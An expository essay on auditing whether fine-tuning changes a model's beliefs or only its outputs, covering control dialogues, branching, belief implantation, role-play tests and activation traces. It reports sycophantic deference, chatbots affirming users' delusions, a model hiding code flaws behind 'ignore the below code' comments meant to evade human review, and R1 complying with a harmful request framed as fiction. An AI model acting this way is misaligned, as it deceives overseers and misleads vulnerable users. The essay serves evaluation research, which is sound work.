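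The distinction between revision and drift applies to a model's answers only by analogy, with the auditor as the one who nudges. If a model's second briefing gives more space to cost, that is a reasonable revision when the auditor has told it that the council dropped the discount for low earners, but drift when the auditor has only asked three times whether it is sure it has been fair to drivers.

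Myakala and colleagues gave their annotators a log of the new facts introduced in each session, and an auditor could keep one for each turn. The log makes it easy to find changes that followed no new fact, but it helps less when a fact and pressure arrive in the same message. Even a bare "Are you sure?" gives the model information, because it suggests that the user may be dissatisfied.

The right size for a warranted revision is also hard to determine. For coin flips, the formula gives the exact answer, and Samanta and colleagues found that larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. No formula determines how much more a briefing should stress cost once the discount is gone. Even a fully warranted revision is not evidence that training changed the model unless the baseline model revises its answer differently.

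### Which answer is the model's belief

This question matters in practice when models talk with people who hold delusional beliefs. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) describes emerging cases of delusions associated with chatbots. Common themes include messianic revelations, conscious AI and a romantic bond with the model, so the model is often part of the delusion. A model might reject a user's claim to be a prophet when the user makes it in a single message, but affirm it after several hundred messages of sympathetic conversation.

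If a belief is a pattern across situations, a description of the model's belief must include both its rejection of the claim in isolation and its affirmation of the claim late in a sympathetic conversation. Two opposing views are then both wrong, because each counts only one of these responses as the belief. On the first view, the isolated answer is the model's belief and the conversation distorted it. On the second, the isolated answer is only a trained response to an obvious warning sign, and the conversation shows what the model really treats as true.

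The answer a model gives late in a conversation matters more to the person in that conversation, but its answer to an isolated question matters more if the model is used to screen single messages. An auditor who doesn't know how people will use the model should report both.

404 Media, a technology news site, describes tests in which the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious, rather than more compliant, the longer a delusional chat went on. Researchers have real transcripts from only a few affected people, so the rates they measure may not hold for other users.

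Sometimes a model's text shows that it is deferring to the user. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, Llama 3.3 70B adds 20 and 25 to get 45, then writes that the total is 50 "to align with your suggestion". It seems unlikely that the model had come to believe the sum was 50. A change of framing rarely leaves such clear evidence, because a briefing that puts cost first doesn't contradict anything earlier in the conversation. Internal readouts don't settle the matter either, since they can also drift from turn to turn.

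### Branching

To follow a model's framing through a dialogue, the auditor has to ask about it repeatedly, and each question can influence the next answer. For example, asking after every turn whether the charge is mainly about air quality or cost would keep presenting the model with both frames.

Branching removes this effect. After each turn, the auditor copies the conversation so far, adds the measuring question to the copy, records the answer and discards the copy. The original conversation then continues without the question or its answer.

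Samanta and colleagues measured the models' judgements of fault by adding a multiple-choice question after each segment of a post and reading the probabilities of the options, without altering the conversation itself. They also averaged the results over different orders of the options.

Branching can also show changes that leave no trace in the conversation. In a game of twenty questions, a model might choose an animal and then answer yes or no to questions about it. Asking for the animal would end the game, but an auditor can ask in a copy of the conversation after every turn. If the answer is "cat" after the third turn and "fox" after the sixth, the model has changed its choice, even if its replies fit both animals. Similarly, a model's framing of the city charge could change while the conversation was about opening dates and payment methods.

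The auditor can put the question to fifty copies and get a precise rate for that point in the conversation. But the fifty answers share one history, so the auditor still needs to run more dialogues. Branching also removes only the effect of the measuring question. The other questions in the dialogue still influence the model, and measuring their effect requires a control.

### Control dialogues

In a control dialogue, the baseline model goes through the same script as the changed model. The following numbers are invented. They give the share of answers that present the cost to commuters as the main problem:

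| | Before the dialogue | After the dialogue | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 8% | 20% | 12 points |
| Changed model | 10% | 37% | 27 points |

An auditor who ran the dialogue only with the changed model might conclude that it had uncovered a hidden shift of 27 points. The baseline model rose by 12 points without the training, so 12 of the 27 belong to the dialogue. The other 15 come from the difference between the models:

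$$(37-10)-(20-8) = 15$$

The 15 points mean that training changed how the model responds to this script. The shift is conditional, so users will encounter it only if their conversations resemble the script in the relevant way.

A dialogue can produce part of what it measures and still be a sensitive test. In this example, the models differ by 2 percentage points before the dialogue, and an auditor would need about 3,200 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% false-alarm rate. After the dialogue, they differ by 17 points, and the auditor would need about 110 dialogues per model for the same chance. Detecting the 15-point difference between the two models' increases would take about 195 dialogues per model, because all four percentages contain sampling error. This last figure assumes that a model's first and last answers vary independently.

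The subtraction is valid only if the script would add the same number of percentage points to both models. If it instead adds the same amount to their log-odds, it would raise the changed model from 10% to about 24%, leaving 13 points due to the training instead of 15. The two assumptions give more different results when the models start far apart. If the changed model started at 40%, the same increase in log-odds would raise it to 66%. Subtracting would then attribute an extra 14 points to the training, although the script had the same effect on both models in log-odds.

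Training may also have made the model more suggestible in general, as training to express feelings seems to have done in the Llama and Gemma models. To check, the auditor can write a second script that pushes towards air quality as strongly as the original pushes towards cost. If the changed model moves further than the baseline in both directions, it has become more suggestible. If it moves further only towards cost, its framing of the charge has shifted.

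### Adaptive auditors and replayed transcripts

A control dialogue works only if both models get the same questions, but an adaptive auditor such as Petri bases its questions on each model's replies. Suppose the changed model mentions parking costs in its first reply and the baseline model mentions asthma. The auditor then asks the changed model about household budgets and the baseline model about hospital admissions. By the fifth turn, the two models frame the charge very differently, but the questions they received also framed it differently, and may have turned a small initial difference into a large one.

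Replaying fixed transcripts restores the match, because both models write only the last answer to the same conversation. Replaying conversations from both models also shows how much of a late difference comes from the history. In this invented example, the model that writes the last answer is sometimes continuing a conversation that the other model began:

| Model that writes the last answer | After the baseline model's conversation | After the changed model's conversation |
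|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 20% | 28% |
| Changed model | 30% | 37% |

The difference between the original dialogues is still 17 points, from 20% to 37%. When both models continue the same conversation, they differ by only 9 or 10 points. The remaining 7 or 8 points come from differences earlier in the conversation. With a fixed script, those would be differences in the models' own replies, but an adaptive auditor can also ask each model different questions, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

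The auditor should replay an equal number of randomly chosen conversations from each model. Picking only the transcripts in which the changed model talked most about commuters would fill the history with that frame and push both models towards it.

Replaying a transcript is less realistic because the model has to continue from replies that it did not write and might never have written. If the changed model would normally mention commuter costs by the second turn, its own conversations would seldom contain four turns on air quality. Given a transcript that does, it may keep discussing air quality to stay consistent with the earlier replies, and the replay would then understate the shift.

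## When a difference in answers is a change in belief

Suppose control dialogues and replays confirm that training has made a model more likely to present the city charge as a cost to commuters. The framing shift is then real, because framing is a property of the text. It is a separate question whether the model's outlook on the charge has changed. At least four explanations would fit:

- The model's belief has changed. It now treats the cost to commuters as the most important thing about the charge, and this affects whatever it does with the subject.
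- The model is playing a role. It writes what a motoring organisation's spokesperson would write, and would stop if the role ended.
- The model has learned a manner of speaking. For example, training may have taught it to open every briefing with a sum of money.
- The model is recalling text. Its training documents included briefings on this charge that opened with the cost, and it reproduces them.

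All four predict the same briefings on the city charge, so an auditor who reads only those briefings can't tell them apart. Researchers have studied this problem mainly with implanted facts, where they know what the model is supposed to believe.

### Four question formats

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, tested whether training had made models believe false claims. For each claim they wrote two background descriptions, one of a world where the claim holds and one of the real world. From each pair they generated questions in four formats:

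- MCQ Knowledge is a multiple-choice question with four options, one of which matches the implanted claim. The true answer may not be among them.
- MCQ Distinguish is a multiple-choice question that offers both the implanted claim and the truth.
- Open-Ended Belief is an open question on the topic. A judge model decides whether the answer fits the false version or the true one better.
- Generative Distinguish shows the model both descriptions and asks it to reason about which is more likely to be true.

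The four formats differ in whether they draw attention to a possible falsehood and whether the model can reason before it answers. In all four, models trained on synthetic documents scored higher than those that weren't, but scores on Generative Distinguish were lower for less plausible claims.

A model can act on a claim in one format and reject it in another, as with the false law of gravity. In one experiment, researchers implanted in a model the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment such as "ignore the below code". When they then instructed the model to hide security flaws in its code, it sometimes added such comments, even though its Generative Distinguish score for the claim was close to zero.

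### A model that only pretends

A small replication from October 2025 tested whether the four formats can distinguish belief from pretence. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content (the sugar helps to preserve it). Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 50 questions in each format. Before this training, the model almost never endorsed the claim.

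The researcher then told the original model, in a system prompt, to pretend the claim was true and answer every question accordingly. It scored 100% in all four formats, higher than the model trained on the documents. Its scores stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also stated the true fact or warned that the model's training had included something false.

Weaker hints also raised scores. Stating the claim in the system prompt made a large difference only on MCQ Knowledge. But when the researcher added ten examples of answers that went along with obvious falsehoods, such as that the Pacific is smaller than Lake Superior, the prompted model outscored the trained one in every format. The researcher concludes that models sometimes treat a flat statement of an implausible claim as an instruction to play along, and that a high score in these formats doesn't show whether a model believes the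 claim or is playing along.

#### Questions where the belief would do harm

To fix this, the researcher tried questions where acting on the claim would hurt someone. The researcher expected a model trained to avoid harm to drop a pretence at that point but still act on a real belief. The new claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink. In the test questions, users made clear that they were about to drink undiluted bleach, for instance because they were dehydrated and had no Gatorade.

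No version of the model went along with the claim in more than about 20% of answers. The model instructed to pretend again scored highest, though the researcher had expected the trained model to.

This result might mean that the test is impossible to pass, though the researcher doubts it because Llama readily recommends drinks that it takes to be sports drinks. The researcher's main guess was that the training had failed to implant the claim. A commenter who had worked with synthetic documents agreed, because the trained model had also scored very low in the two open formats. The commenter suggested teaching a claim that is harmless by itself and dangerous only when combined with something else. For example, a model could learn that uranium is lighter than air and then advise someone who plans to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

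A harmful request also doesn't reliably make a model drop a role. The same researcher later gave DeepSeek's R1 a harmful request within a scenario that the prompt labelled as fiction. R1 acknowledged in its reasoning that the scenario was fictional, and complied anyway.

Few framings of a road charge could hurt anyone, so the test would need a milder conflict. An auditor could ask both models for a 40-word notice to parents of children with asthma, where every word about commuter costs would take space from what those readers need. If the changed model still devoted half the notice to commuters, its emphasis would have outweighed the user's purpose. That would be harder to explain as a superficial habit, though the model could still be playing a role.

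### Does a test have to withstand pretence?

One objection to the replication is that the test was never meant for a model told to pretend. A false result in that case doesn't make it a worse test, just as a pregnancy test is no worse for giving a false result when someone adds hormones to the sample. The researcher accepts this objection for models in ordinary use, where users ask sincere questions and models generally answer sincerely.

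The objection holds for a typical before-and-after audit. If both models receive the same neutral request, with no system prompt or earlier conversation, nobody has asked either model to play a part. The objection is weaker when the change came through context. A long document by a motoring campaigner might persuade a model, but the model might also take it as a cue for the kind of text the user wants. The objection also fails when a developer uses the test to choose between training methods, because the highest-scoring method may be the one that best teaches the model to play a part.

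Training can produce something like role-play even without an instruction to pretend. A 2026 research note, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, describes a model trained on about 20,000 documents that presented Qwen3 as holding a false belief and made clear that the belief was false. In one case, the belief concerned an obscure point of biochemistry. The model then answered questions about the subject under five different system prompts.

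The model generally asserted the falsehood more often when the prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude or was absent, and most often when the prompt told it to role-play Qwen3. But after training on the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, it repeated the myth as often under the name Claude as under the name Qwen3. The model asserted falsehoods less often when they could harm the user, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only at high temperatures.

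An auditor can therefore check for framing by requesting the same briefing under several system prompts, including one that gives the model another name. If the emphasis on commuters appears only under the system prompt of the motoring organisation's own assistant, role-play becomes more likely. However, the model may just be following the prompt, since "You are Qwen3" could itself be an instruction to behave as Qwen3 would.

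Another check is to end the role explicitly. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini invented scenarios from a test of honesty, such as one where it guards a secret facility under the White House. When they told Gemini it could stop role-playing and asked who it was, it almost always identified itself as Gemini. But when a plain system prompt had told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to get the model to drop that identity. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They take this as evidence that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes about itself, and that a plausible prompt may be more likely to do so.

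They also argue that fine-tuning a belief into a model doesn't settle whether the model holds it, because the auditor still has to check with the same kinds of test. A framing that persists after the model is told to stop role-playing is less likely to be a role, but the instruction can't rule out a role that the model has learned to keep up.

### Ratings and confidence

An auditor could try to avoid these complications by asking the model to rate its own outlook, for instance how much the cost to commuters matters to it on a scale from 0 to 9. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with internal readouts for four mood-like states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), so their results apply to beliefs only by analogy.

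Researchers had eight open models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, hold 100 ten-turn conversations each. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model for a rating in the copy. They took one readout from the model's reply preceding the rating question and another just before the model gave its rating.

The ratings were only weakly related to the readout from before the question. When that readout was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. When the readout from after the question was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations higher. Over the ten turns, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding readouts from before the question fell.

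Asking the rating question shifted the readouts by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in the conversation without it. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. So the rating seems to depend mostly on a state that the question has already changed. The link between the readouts and the rating was stronger after the question, but part of that could be an artefact, because the readout may pick up the number the model is about to give. The models also couldn't reason before they answered.

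This is a reason to take any readout of framing while the model is writing a briefing, before anyone asks about emphasis. The auditor could build the readout much as Martorell and Bianchi built theirs, by instructing the model to write some briefings that stress air quality and others that stress cost, then finding the average difference in its activations between the two sets.

Confidence is no simpler to measure. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four signals through the same conversations about short factual questions:

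- the confidence that the model states as a number
- the probability that it gives to the words of its answer
- an internal readout, which Tran trained to predict whether first answers were correct and then left unchanged
- the probability that it answers "true" when asked whether its own answer is true

In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the four signals moved differently on the same turns. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when the answers stayed as good or improved, while the probability of the answer's words often rose. The readout rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it seems to have tracked which answer the model would keep rather than which was true. The fourth signal hardly moved unless the user proposed a wrong answer. When the model switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one, it fell by 0.85 on average.

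An auditor who measured only stated confidence in these conversations would have concluded that the model was becoming less confident in its answers, while the readout alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. The finding about the readout had some support in Llama 3 8B, but in four other models it did not hold on questions that Tran had kept out of the readout's training.

The models in Tran's conversations also showed a simple form of recall. They almost never corrected an error when the user just asked again, but often did when the user supplied the right answer. On two of the question sets, 70–91% of the corrected answers from the Qwen2.5 and Llama models repeated the user's words exactly. A changed answer that copies text from the conversation is weak evidence of a new belief, as is a briefing that repeats phrases from the model's training documents.

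### Traces in the activations

If the answers are ambiguous, the auditor can compare the two models' activations instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs both models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the baseline model's activations from the changed model's, then averages the differences over all the texts.

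One way to interpret the average difference is to convert it into the words it makes more likely. Another is to add a scaled-up version to the changed model's activations while the model responds to an unrelated request. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about tripling the risk on high-growth stocks.

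The study covers 33 models fine-tuned in four ways, including models with implanted facts. An agent based on GPT-5 used the results to work out what each model had learned. It was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Such traces can show that a model has changed without showing that its framing of a subject has changed. The method would probably turn up words like "driver" and "fuel" in a model fine-tuned on a motoring organisation's press releases, but it would probably turn up much the same words in a model fine-tuned on neutral traffic reports. The auditor would learn that the model had been trained on texts about driving, but would still have to read its briefings to find out what they stress.

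The absence of a trace doesn't rule out a change either. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although in some cases the model also learned the intended change less well. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to very uniform training data. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. This warning also applies to much of the evidence on implanted facts, which comes from such models.

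### What would count as a change of outlook

No single measure separates the four explanations, but they predict different patterns across tests. The table shows where each would lead us to expect more emphasis on cost than in the baseline model:

| Test | Changed outlook | Role-play | Manner of speaking | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing on the city charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same briefing, after an instruction to drop any role | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
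| Briefing on a similar charge in an invented city, with new figures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak or none |
| Choosing three things to measure in the charge's first year | Yes | Yes | No | Weak or none |
| Briefing on a museum's new roof | No | Unclear | Yes | No |

The prompt about an invented city tests whether the model is just recalling its training documents, since none of them describes that city. The task of choosing what to measure tests whether the change is just a manner of speaking, since it has no opening sentence in which to put a sum of money. The briefing on the museum roof is a control. If the changed model also opens that briefing with the price, it has probably learned to put money first on any subject.

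The experiments in *what happens when you train models on false facts* show why both neighbouring topics and controls are necessary. After training on a false fact, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model's control beliefs were more stable, but its related beliefs did not always change much. An auditor who tested only related topics would have been too easily convinced by the smaller model's change.

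A framing shift usually weakens on more distant topics, but this doesn't mean it is shallow. The political shift in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* still appeared on the gender bias task, which is hard to explain as recall.

An auditor could reasonably say that the model's outlook on road charges has changed if the emphasis on cost appears in the first four tests but not in the control. A suitable readout, taken while the model writes, would add support but couldn't replace the tests. If the emphasis appears only in briefings, the auditor can conclude only that the model now writes briefings that put cost first. Many real cases will fall in between, because a belief, understood as a pattern across situations, can be partial.

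A real change of outlook can fail this standard. If each of the first four tests has a sensitivity of 80% and their errors are independent, a real change will show up in all four only 41% of the time. With a sensitivity of 95% each, that rises to 81%. The control also needs a large sample, because with 100 answers from each model and a rate of about 10% in both, the data are still compatible with a rise of about 8 percentage points.

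### When the output is what matters

Many audits don't need to establish whether a model's beliefs have changed. If a council publishes a model's briefings, residents read about the cost to commuters first, whether the model believes anything, plays a role or repeats a press release. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical to measure behaviour directly, without deciding what the model believes. The research note on Qwen3 makes a similar point about role-play. Its long system prompt resembles those that companies probably use, so whether the prompt elicits a belief or role-play may not matter for predicting how their assistants will behave.

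The explanation matters when an auditor has to predict what the model will do in untested situations. If the council plans to let the model draft its transport budget as well, a changed outlook could affect the spending, but a habit of opening briefings with a price probably would not. The remedy also depends on the explanation. A different system prompt may be enough to stop the model playing a role, and a style instruction may correct a habit. If the model is reciting a press release, the developer can retrain it without that document. A changed outlook would probably need broader retraining, followed by the same tests on new topics.
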